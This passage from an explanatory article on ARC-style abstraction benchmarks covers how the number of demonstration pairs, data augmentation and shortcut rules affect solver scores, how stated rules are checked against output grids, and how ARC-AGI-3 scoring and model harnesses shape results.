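| 10 | 38.6% |
| 100 | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 54.0% |

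More examples of other rules clearly help with a new rule. Ten extra pairs per task added 7 points and a hundred added 21, but on ConceptARC-100, 21 extra pairs per task added 60. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks and training methods, but it suggests that most of VARC's gain came from seeing more examples of the rule itself. Giving 24 pairs to half of the ConceptARC-100 tasks and three to the rest would test this. If the tasks with three pairs also improved, the extra data would have helped in general.

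The more important limit for the argument about benchmarks is that the jump to 77.4% shows how many examples VARC's kind of network needs, and a solver that reasons about the pairs may need far fewer. VARC learns a rule by adjusting its weights a little at a time, which usually takes many examples. On the same kind of three-pair tasks, Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of test inputs right and VARC got 18%, so the three pairs already contained much of the information that VARC failed to extract.

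We don't know whether the language models would also have gained, because Mondorf and colleagues tested them only with three pairs. On hidden programs and altered sums, language models generally improved when given dozens of examples, but by much less than VARC did. *Continual-ARC*, which draws on Hodel's generators, lets language models request up to eight pairs per test input, one at a time. Its main measure adds the number of pairs requested to the number of wrong answers submitted, so it doesn't isolate how an extra pair affects accuracy.

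### How solvers stretch three pairs

A solver that can't get more pairs can reuse the ones it has. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues turned each task into several smaller practice tasks. With pairs A, B and C, the model is trained to predict C's output from A and B, then B's from A and C, then A's from B and C. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, training on these leave-one-out tasks and altered copies of them improved accuracy on ARC. The practice tasks have the same form as the real test, and each has a known correct output.

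The drawback is that each practice task has one fewer pair than the original, so a task with two pairs leaves only one to learn from. If only the omitted pair shows some part of the rule, the model can't infer that part from the remaining pairs and is being trained to guess.

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, had this problem with a solver that uses leave-one-out checks to decide which properties of an object matter. With three pairs, for example, it might learn from two that colour determines which objects move, then check this on the third. They report that this works for many tasks, but that some need all the pairs together. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, their solver reproduced every demonstration pair in 33.5% of tasks but solved only 3.0% of the set.

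A designer can choose pairs that make leave-one-out practice safer. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a set of 12,000 generated rules in which each task has five demonstration pairs and one test pair. For most rules, the generator compared the intended rule with a shortlist of similar ones and accepted a task only if each alternative failed on at least two of the six pairs. Whichever pair a solver leaves out, the other five rule out every alternative on the shortlist. This condition would be much harder to meet with only three pairs.

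The other common method is to alter the grids. For each new task, VARC makes two flipped and three rotated versions and recolours each in ten ways, which gives 51 tasks including the original. With three pairs per task and 100 passes through them, the network trains on 15,300 examples before it answers. This training takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.

Altered copies add no evidence about the rule, and one equation shows why. Call the alteration g, and suppose rule R turns input x into output y. The altered pair is then g(x) and g(y), and a matching altered rule always fits it:

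(g R g⁻¹)(g(x)) = g(y)

Any rule that fits the original pairs, even a wrong one, can be made to fit altered copies of them by undoing the alteration, applying the rule and redoing the alteration. For example, if one object is both the tallest and the largest in every pair, turning the grids on their side won't show which property mattered.

Altered copies can rule out a candidate rule only if the solver assumes that the alteration leaves the true rule unchanged. In the guide's miniature task, flipping the grids from left to right rules out "use the colour in the left-hand column", but only for a solver that assumes left and right don't matter. That assumption would be wrong in a task about objects sliding to the left. VARC avoids the problem by giving each altered version its own task embedding, so it can treat "slide left" and "slide right" as different rules.

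Altered copies are best understood as a way to give a network priors that people already have, such as the idea that a pattern stays the same when its colour changes. They are useful for this, since VARC solved 26.4% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks using only each task's own pairs and their copies, with no training on other tasks. But much of what these networks need to use a few pairs well comes from other tasks. Training on hundreds of tasks beforehand raised VARC's score to 54.5%, and Vakde's small network fell from 44% to 20% when he trained it on each task separately.

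Training intensively on so few pairs can also teach a model a coincidental feature of them. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes a task in which two of the three output grids happened to be three rows by four columns. A model tuned on the pairs gave the wrong answer, possibly because it had learned to expect that shape. The comparison method, which only put the pairs in the prompt, solved the task.

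Reusing the pairs seems to help weaker models most. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) tested a method that runs the model in whichever way best fits each task's two or three pairs. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 27.1% to 42.9%, and to 54.0% when 15 versions fitted to different subsets of the pairs voted on the answer. Qwen3-8B, which scored 73.3% on the same tasks without the method, fell to 69.9%.

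### Better solvers with the same pairs

Changing the solver while holding the pairs fixed makes a large difference to accuracy. On ConceptARC-100, Qwen3-32B got 10.50% of test inputs right, while the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B got 63.48%. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports a similar effect on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, under the competition's limits on time and hardware. Its best system that retrained on each task's pairs averaged 33.06%. A reasoning model that didn't retrain on them rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because of a better procedure for running it, and a larger one reached 56.67%.

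A solver's familiarity with the tasks also matters. Qwen3.5-27B got 91.11% of test inputs right on the counting tasks in the original ConceptARC but only 33.30% in ConceptARC-100, although both sets supply about three pairs per task. The original usually shows a count as a separate bar, whereas the new tasks draw it as coloured stripes over the input grid. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the striped format less often in training. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the original tasks, which have been public since 2023.

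So far, then, language models' performance has been limited more by the models themselves than by the number of pairs. Adding pairs could still help, particularly with consistency, since even the best model in the study solved all ten test inputs in fewer than a quarter of tasks. This could be tested by giving Qwen3.5-27B 24 pairs per task instead of three, keeping the same ten test inputs, and checking whether the share of fully solved tasks rises as sharply as VARC's did. The ConceptARC-100 programs can already generate the pairs.

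## Whether a correct output shows that the intended rule was found

Ten test inputs show how reliably a solver gets a task right, but not how it does so. It could get all ten right with a shortcut, meaning a rule or cue that fits the pairs, and often the test, but isn't the rule the designer had in mind. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledged that a few tasks in the original ConceptARC allow this. In some, the correct output is a copy of the test input, so a program that copies the input when it finds no other rule will get them right. Each concept has ten different tasks, though, and they thought it highly unlikely that shortcuts would solve most of them. This variety supports the score for a whole concept, but a single correct grid could still come from a shortcut.

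In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It sometimes described the right output grid but gave a wrong rule, and sometimes gave the right rule but described a wrong grid. The researchers scored only the grids, so the first kind of answer counted as a success and the second as a failure.

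### Asking for the rule in words

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC's 480 test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for an output grid and a rule in plain English, and scored the two separately. The models saw the tasks once as text, with a number for each colour, and once as images. They compared the models' answers with unpublished answers from the people in the original ConceptARC study, who had seen images.

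The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that fit the pairs and express the intended idea, those that fit the pairs without expressing it, and those that don't fit the pairs. The table gives the results for one attempt per test input, with the models free to run Python code. The last three columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule |
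|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People | images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

With text input, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those rules raises the human figure to about 9%.

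In one task, the input is a line of coloured cells, and the output is a single cell in the colour from the middle of the line. Claude's unintended rule was to take the least frequent colours and choose the one with the second-smallest code number, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits every demonstration pair and gave the right answer on the test. Like the arithmetic rule for drawing a border, it relies on code numbers that people never see.

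Other unintended rules use only the picture. In one task, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule usually finds the right shape, because a covered shape is missing some of its cells, and it would have worked on all of that task's test inputs. Adding more test inputs of the same kind would not have exposed the rule.

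Whether a rule counts as intended is sometimes debatable. For a task about what lies inside a shape, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an area of background connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues counted this as an unintended stand-in for the idea of "inside", but being connected to the edge is close to what "outside" means. When four members of the team independently sorted 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between o3 and people is too large for such disagreements to explain easily.

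### Where grids overrate a model and where they underrate it

On text, o3 scores slightly higher than people when only the grids are judged, at 75.6% against 73%. If an answer counts only when the grid is right and the rule is the intended one, o3 drops to 55%. People drop to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear rules were the intended ones. People therefore match or beat o3 on this measure unless nearly all of their unclear rules were wrong.

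When tasks were presented as images, grid accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% of test inputs but a correct grid for only 5.8%, and o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% and a correct grid for 29.2%. Many of the failures were visual errors, such as a miscounted grid size or a slightly misplaced object. When o3 was given images instead of text, its rate of correct grids fell by 46 percentage points, but its rate of intended rules fell by only about 17.

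In the same data for text inputs, the grid was correct about 95% of the time when o3 or Gemini gave the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when either gave an unintended rule that fitted the pairs. One correct grid is therefore only weak evidence that a model found the intended rule, since by this rough estimate it is less than twice as likely with that rule as with such a shortcut. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have only one test input, so they provide only one grid to check.

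The models' rules also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test inputs three times, as text and without Python. Each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, although the overall share of its rules in each category hardly changed. This supports one explanation for the uneven results on ConceptARC-100, that a model finds the intended rule on some attempts and a different one on others. It also means that "o3 uses a shortcut on this task" is usually too strong.

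### Right answers before right rules

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model needs more examples to state a rule than to answer correctly. The rules change short lists of numbers. One replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. The model had to state the rule in one test and apply it to a new list in another. With five examples of a rule on three-number lists, GPT-4o answered correctly 68% of the time but stated the rule correctly only 41% of the time. Claude 3.5 scored 79% and 44%.

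The researchers then varied the number of examples for 100 cases and recorded how many each model needed to first give the right answer and to first give the right rule. In the great majority of cases, the models needed fewer examples for the answer than for the rule.

Their explanation is that models rely on examples close to the new case. A model that has seen 3, 3, 7 become 10, 10, 7 can make a good guess about 3, 4, 7 without the full rule. To test this, they controlled how close the examples were. On five-number lists with five examples, GPT-4o scored 66% when the examples were random. It scored 84% when every number in every example was within 1 of the matching number in the test list, and 49% when every number was more than 1 away. When GPT-4o solved a list using close examples, it also did well on other lists near that one, but much less well across the full range.

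Li and colleagues concluded that language models are poor at reasoning from rules, but the order in which correct answers and correct rules appeared doesn't quite prove that. A slightly wrong rule still gives the right answer for some inputs, so even a solver that always worked from a rule would often answer correctly before its rule was fully right. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) raises another objection, that studies of this kind don't check whether the examples fit only one rule, so a "wrong" rule may be a reasonable reading of ambiguous evidence. Even if both objections hold, a right answer doesn't show that the solver found the right rule. In ARC, a test input very similar to a demonstration pair is therefore a poor test of whether the solver found the rule.

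### Five tests of the same rule

Sorting rules by hand is slow and takes judgement. *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, avoids both by checking whether a model can use a rule in several ways. Beger and colleagues gave five models the demonstration pairs from each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and set five tests, each in a fresh prompt:

- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable input.
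- Classification: say which of five new pairs follow the rule, with all five judgements correct.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- Inversion: given an output grid, find an input that would produce it.

They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that no model could have seen in training. The figures below combine two runs.

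| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five tests | ARC-AGI-1: all five if independent | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

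The three proprietary models score 84% to 89% on ordinary output grids, while the five models range from 21% to 58% on all five tests. The order of the models also changes. Kimi is last on output grids, 24 points behind Claude, but roughly level with Claude on the five tests.

The fall looks dramatic, but some of it would occur however well the models understood the rules, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The column headed "if independent" shows how much harder, by multiplying a model's success rates on the five separate tests. For GPT-5.4, the calculation is

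0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.340

GPT-5.4 passed all five on 46.6% of tasks. Every model beat its baseline, as we would expect if some tasks are easier than others on every test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall is due to poor understanding. Independent errors alone could produce a fall this large. A model with an 84.2% chance of passing each of five independent tests, which was GPT-5.4's score on output grids, would pass all five only 42% of the time.

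The researchers knew this and ran a fairer comparison. They took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and repeated each test ten times. Taking the five different tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for taking a single test five times. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures, and using different tests added about five percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5). That increase depends heavily on the generation test. Without it, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

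This comparison covers one model and 20 tasks it had already done well on, so different tests might reveal more with other models or tasks. But it doesn't support treating the fall from 84% to 47% as the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved without finding the rule.

Many failures also came from models that had apparently found the rule. In 639 cases, GPT-5.4 wrote a program that was correct on all of a task's original pairs and its test input. In 113 of those cases, it still produced an incorrect pair when asked to invent one, and only about a third of the incorrect pairs followed the rule in its program. A shortcut that the model applied consistently would have produced pairs that matched its program, so the rest were either slips or came from a different rule that the model worked out when given the new prompt.

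Arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the P-ARC results, because the output-grid scores fell as well, to between 17% and 64%. The ARC-AGI-1 training tasks have been public since 2019, and some developers have said that their models trained on them. Familiarity with those tasks may explain part of the drop, but the new tasks are probably harder too. Two or three colleagues tried each new task, and the team kept it if at least one produced the right output grid, but nobody measured how often people pass all five tests. This is the main gap in the evidence, because a score of 8% would mean much less if people managed only 30%.

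The classification test has another weakness when a task's demonstration pairs fit two rules. Some of the incorrect pairs in P-ARC use outputs that people drew by mistake or that a task's author invented as plausible errors, and the models accepted between 47% and 71% of these. Beger and colleagues point out that a pair they labelled incorrect may still follow another rule that fits the demonstration pairs, so the models may have been reasonable to accept some of them.

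### How people compare

People can usually explain an ARC task well enough for someone else to solve it, so it seems fair to expect the same of models, even though people solve many tasks that they can't explain well. Moskvichev and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote instructions for ARC tasks, and other people tried to follow them without seeing the demonstration pairs. The instructions were good enough about 88% of the time, which is a high rate for such a demanding check, though it leaves some incomplete rules. In the ConceptARC data, at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test inputs, so the pairs nearly always contained enough for somebody to find it.

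Wrong answers show more clearly how people fall short. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer in *H-ARC*. They started from a program for the correct rule and had a language model suggest small changes until the program reproduced the person's wrong grid. This worked for about half of the 7,402 wrong attempts they analysed. Among those, 20.9% matched a rule that fitted some of the demonstration pairs but not all, and only 1.7% matched a rule that fitted every pair. The partial rules fitted the first pairs on the screen more often than the last ones, which suggests that some people settled on a rule early and didn't check it against the rest.

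The same method gave somewhat higher figures for models. On tasks where both people and models made mistakes, 6.7% of Qwen3.5-27B's reconstructed errors fitted every pair, compared with 3.0% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort.

These shares are far below the ConceptARC study's result for o3 on text, where 52% of incorrect grids came with an unintended rule that fitted all the pairs. The two studies used different tasks, models and methods of finding rules. LeGris and colleagues could find only rules a few edits away from the correct program, while o3's stated rules could take any form, including ones based on colour codes. The true share of errors with a rule that fits every pair is therefore uncertain. Only LeGris and colleagues provide evidence that this share is higher for models than for people, because the ConceptARC study has no rules for people's incorrect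 grids.

### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model might also solve a task one way and describe it another. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) notes that people can learn rules they can't put into words, and that the same may be true of models. In *MIRAGE*, showing GPT-4o five solved problems beforehand raised the accuracy of its stated rules from 46% to 63%, while the accuracy of its answers stayed at 76%. The examples evidently taught it how to express a rule, and its earlier descriptions had understated what it could do.

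In the ConceptARC study, the stated rule matched the grid in more than 92% of the cases the team could judge, whether the grid was right or wrong. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the grids, but it can't show that the rule came first. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the correlation between stating the rules and completing tasks efficiently was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. A trend across models doesn't establish that a particular correct answer came from a correct rule, and a correlation of 0.54 allows many exceptions.

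In a small experiment that did not rely on stated rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten colour numbers with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The symbols leave the intended rules unchanged but remove the order of the numbers, so we would expect a drop if GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on that order. The drop could also come from the unfamiliar format, since models have seen many ARC grids written with digits. Either way, part of the original score depended on something other than the rule.

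### Stronger models and more effort

All of these models are weaker than today's best. The ConceptARC study used 2025 models without their highest reasoning settings, and *PotARCin* mostly used low effort to save money. Reasoning effort matters on the five tests. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five on 37.6% of tasks when it could think first and on 21.8% when it couldn't.

More effort doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts, though. Raising o3 from low to medium effort on text, without Python, increased its correct grids from 68.3% to 77.1%, but the share of those grids with an intended rule fell from 72.3% to 68.4%. Among the errors that LeGris and colleagues reconstructed, rules that fitted every pair were also most common in the two most accurate set-ups. A capable model is less likely to stop at a rule that one of the pairs contradicts, so more of its remaining mistakes come from rules that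 the pairs can't rule out.

Nobody has published a comparable study of GPT-6.2 or its rivals. Their near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 show that their rules almost always give the intended output on the test inputs, but not whether they would do so on other inputs. A quarter of o3's correct grids rested on the wrong rule, but it would be a mistake to assume the same fraction for these models.

### Whether more pairs make shortcuts rarer

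No study has yet measured this on ARC-style tasks. Both studies by Beger and colleagues used only the pairs that came with each task. *InductionBench* (2025) varied the number of input-output pairs for string rules and found that extra pairs helped more with simple rules than with complex ones, but this result is about the models' overall performance, not which rules they used in place of the intended ones.

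The closest test is O'Brien and colleagues' altered sums, where GPT-5's wrong answers that fitted every example almost disappeared from 16 examples on. This is good evidence that extra examples remove unintended rules that lead to wrong answers. It doesn't cover shortcuts that give the right answer, which are the kind that would mislead a benchmark. VARC's consistency also jumped between 3 and 24 pairs, which could mean that shortcuts were fading or only that the network applied the right rule more reliably.

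An extra pair can eliminate a shortcut only if it contradicts the shortcut and the solver checks the shortcut against it. Most of the partial rules in people's reconstructed errors had already failed on a pair on the screen, so a fourth pair might have changed little for those people. Models that do check have more to gain from a pair that contradicts their shortcut. To rule out Claude's rule for overlapping shapes, for instance, a designer would need a pair in which the bottom shape fills more of its rectangle than a shape lying on top of it.

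## Whether a benchmark should fix the number of examples or measure it

Solvers differ in how much they gain from an extra pair, so a benchmark could give each solver as many pairs as it needs and count them. Chollet suggested something close to this in 2019. He listed the fixed format among ARC's weaknesses, because each task is scored 0 or 1 and a solver has little chance to form a hypothesis, test it and revise it.

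### A score based on feedback

His alternative attaches an example generator to each task and works in rounds:

1. The solver asks for a new test input.
2. It proposes an output.
3. It receives feedback on that output.
4. It repeats these steps until it can reliably give the right output for any new input.

The score is the amount of feedback the solver needed, so lower is better.

Chollet didn't specify what the feedback would contain, and the same solver could get very different scores depending on that choice. If the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", as in ARC, a solver that answers correctly gains a complete new demonstration pair, but one that answers incorrectly learns only that one grid out of a vast number is wrong. If the feedback includes the correct grid, the solver gains a pair every round.

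He also left "reliably" undefined. A solver must give 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is right on more than 95% of inputs. If the required run were shorter, a solver with a partly correct rule would eventually complete it by luck, given enough rounds.

A learning curve avoids this problem by separating learning from testing. The tester gives the solver some number of pairs in a fresh prompt, checks it on new inputs without feedback, and repeats this with other numbers of pairs. VARC's results with 3 and 24 pairs are two points on such a curve.

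### Solvers that tie at three pairs

Suppose solver A gets nothing right without demonstration pairs, but each pair removes 30% of its remaining errors. Solver B gets 53% of test inputs right without any pairs, perhaps because it trained on similar tasks, but each pair removes only 10% of its remaining errors. The table adds a third solver, C, which learns as slowly as B but starts at 88%.

| Pairs seen | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
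|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% | 88% |
| 3 | 66% | 66% | 91% |
| 6 | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| 9 | 96% | 82% | 95% |
| 22 | almost 100% | 95% | 99% |

A benchmark that gives three pairs can't distinguish A from B, but A needs 9 pairs to reach 95% and B needs 22. The main argument for measuring the number of pairs is that a score at one fixed number can't distinguish a better learner from a solver whose prior happens to suit the tasks.

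But C also needs nine pairs, so the two have the same count, although A gains three times as much from each pair. Chollet's rule of comparing only solvers with similar priors avoids this problem. When priors differ, the whole curve is more informative than any single number. The score with no pairs is especially useful because it shows how much a solver can do without learning the rule from the task.

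Real curves would be harder to interpret because the number of errors a pair removes also depends on the solver's prior. Each pair eliminates some wrong rules and leaves others, so a steep curve is not a pure measure of learning ability either.

Priors probably differ widely among current solvers. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models do well where their training covers the subject and answers can be checked exactly. ARC tasks are easy to check, so a developer can repeatedly have a model invent tasks, solve them and verify the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of such tasks, a model may need to learn little to solve a hidden one. The foundation thinks this is how models came to overfit the first two editions.

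### What a fixed number is good for

With a fixed number of pairs, every solver gets the same evidence about a task, and one percentage is enough to compare them. A curve of scores at different numbers of pairs takes more testing and doesn't always rank the solvers clearly. For example, A scores lower than C at three pairs but higher at nine.

Human baselines are also much cheaper when the number of pairs is fixed. Someone who has worked out a rule from six pairs can't be retested on it with three, so each number of pairs needs new people. Repeating *H-ARC* at six different numbers of pairs would take more than 10,000 participants instead of 1,729. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation paid people $115 to $140 to attend a session, plus $5 for each game they completed. It recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people, or roughly $19 to $24 an attempt in attendance fees alone if each person came once.

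A fixed number also fits Chollet's aim that nobody should be able to "buy" a high score with extra data, whereas his feedback score needs a generator for every task. That aim and the feedback score are compatible if the tester keeps the generators secret and counts every example against the solver. But he warned that a developer could still reverse-engineer a single master program that produces all the tasks. ConceptARC-100, whose tasks all combine the same kinds of parts, is more vulnerable to this than puzzles that people invented one at a time.

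A curve would also have to start below three pairs to be informative about today's best models. They already score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so extra pairs could hardly improve their results. Fewer pairs might show differences between them, but often wouldn't determine the rule. After only the first pair of the guide's miniature task, "fill the grid with 1s" is a reasonable answer. A low score with one pair would therefore partly measure how badly a solver guesses what ARC's designers usually have in mind.

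### ARC-AGI-3 and evidence from acting

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, has no demonstration pairs. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and half of the hidden games are reserved for the competition.

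Each action in ARC-AGI-3 gives the player something like a demonstration pair, with a grid before and a grid after, but the player chooses the action. If it can't tell whether an object moves because of its colour or its shape, it can look for an action that would show which. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests how well a solver chooses its experiments, along with planning and working out the goal. In Chollet's 2019 proposal, the solver could ask for another input, but the generator chose it.

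The score compares the number of actions a solver takes with a human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by their number of actions and took roughly the middle one as the baseline. If that person took *h* actions and the solver takes *a*, the solver's score for the level is

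S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

A solver that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The cap stops a solver that finds a trick on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. The paper gives the cap as 115% per level, but the formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows scores up to 132%.

Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A solver that matches the baseline on four levels and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

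An ordinary player scores well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

The action count also includes both the actions spent learning a game and those spent playing it. Suppose a level takes 40 actions for someone who already knows the rules, the human baseline is 50, and a solver takes 60. The solver spends 20 actions exploring, twice as many as the person, and scores 69%. If the level needed only 10 actions, the same amounts of exploration would give totals of 20 for the person and 30 for the solver, and a score of 44%. The foundation estimated how many actions an informed player would need, but the score doesn't subtract that number from the totals.

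### The same model with different memories

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. By September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model each grid, passes on its chosen action, and controls what the model can remember from earlier turns.

ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores used different reasoning settings, but the gap remains large when the setting is the same. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter.

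Faisal reports a similar pattern in the December figures:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not given |

OpenAI had investigated the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of truncating them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well,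 but ARC Prize's own runs on hidden games later showed an even larger gap for Astra.

A solver that forgets what an action revealed may have to take that action again, which lowers its score just as slow learning would. The number of actions alone doesn't show which happened. Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so what it had learned before the test can't explain the 45-point difference at high effort. The difference most likely comes from how much it could retain of what it learned during the game.

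Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. The standard harness runs all companies' models the same way, so it is better for ranking them, but it gives an advantage to models that write good notes. Claude's lead there could come from better notes rather than faster learning.

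Other harnesses give a model more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against their observations and plan with it. They reached 99% on the public games in July without changing any weights, though they used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Frieder's competition agents, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses.

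Such designs can introduce their own prior. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. Even without demonstration pairs, it is evidently still hard to tell a good learner from one that was suitably prepared.

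Ordinary ARC tasks have the advantage of fitting all the pairs in one prompt, so the solver has nothing to remember from earlier turns. A feedback score with 20 rounds would bring back the memory problem. A learning curve would avoid it if each test started with a fresh prompt that included all its pairs.

### More varied pairs or more test inputs

A designer who keeps the grid format and a fixed number of pairs can still vary the pairs more, which helps a solver tell the intended rule from the alternatives. The designer can also add test inputs to help the tester judge whether the solver succeeded.

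Variety doesn't always require extra pairs, as the example of the blue lines and red boxes shows. Changing an existing pair keeps the amount of material small and doesn't make human testing more expensive, but it works only for rival rules the designer has thought of. Adding pairs can catch some of the others, especially if a generator varies features the designer overlooked. But extra pairs also make the task easier and give slow learners more chance to catch up.

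Extra test inputs don't make the rule harder to learn, and they make a partly correct rule less likely to get full credit. But they can make an ambiguous task less fair. Suppose two natural readings of the demonstration pairs agree on 90% of inputs. A solver that chose the unintended reading fails a single test input 10% of the time, but it fails at least one of ten 65% of the time, even though nothing in the pairs favored the intended reading. Adding test inputs therefore makes it more important to vary the pairs.

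Doing both takes more design work, and people have to draw more grids. Scoring also needs some tolerance for slips. If passing requires nine correct outputs out of ten instead of all ten, someone who knows the rule and draws 95% of grids correctly passes 91% of the time, up from 60%. But a solver whose rule works on only 80% of inputs also passes more often, 38% of the time instead of 11%. Reporting both the share of test inputs solved and the share of tasks solved completely would remove the need to choose a single cut-off.
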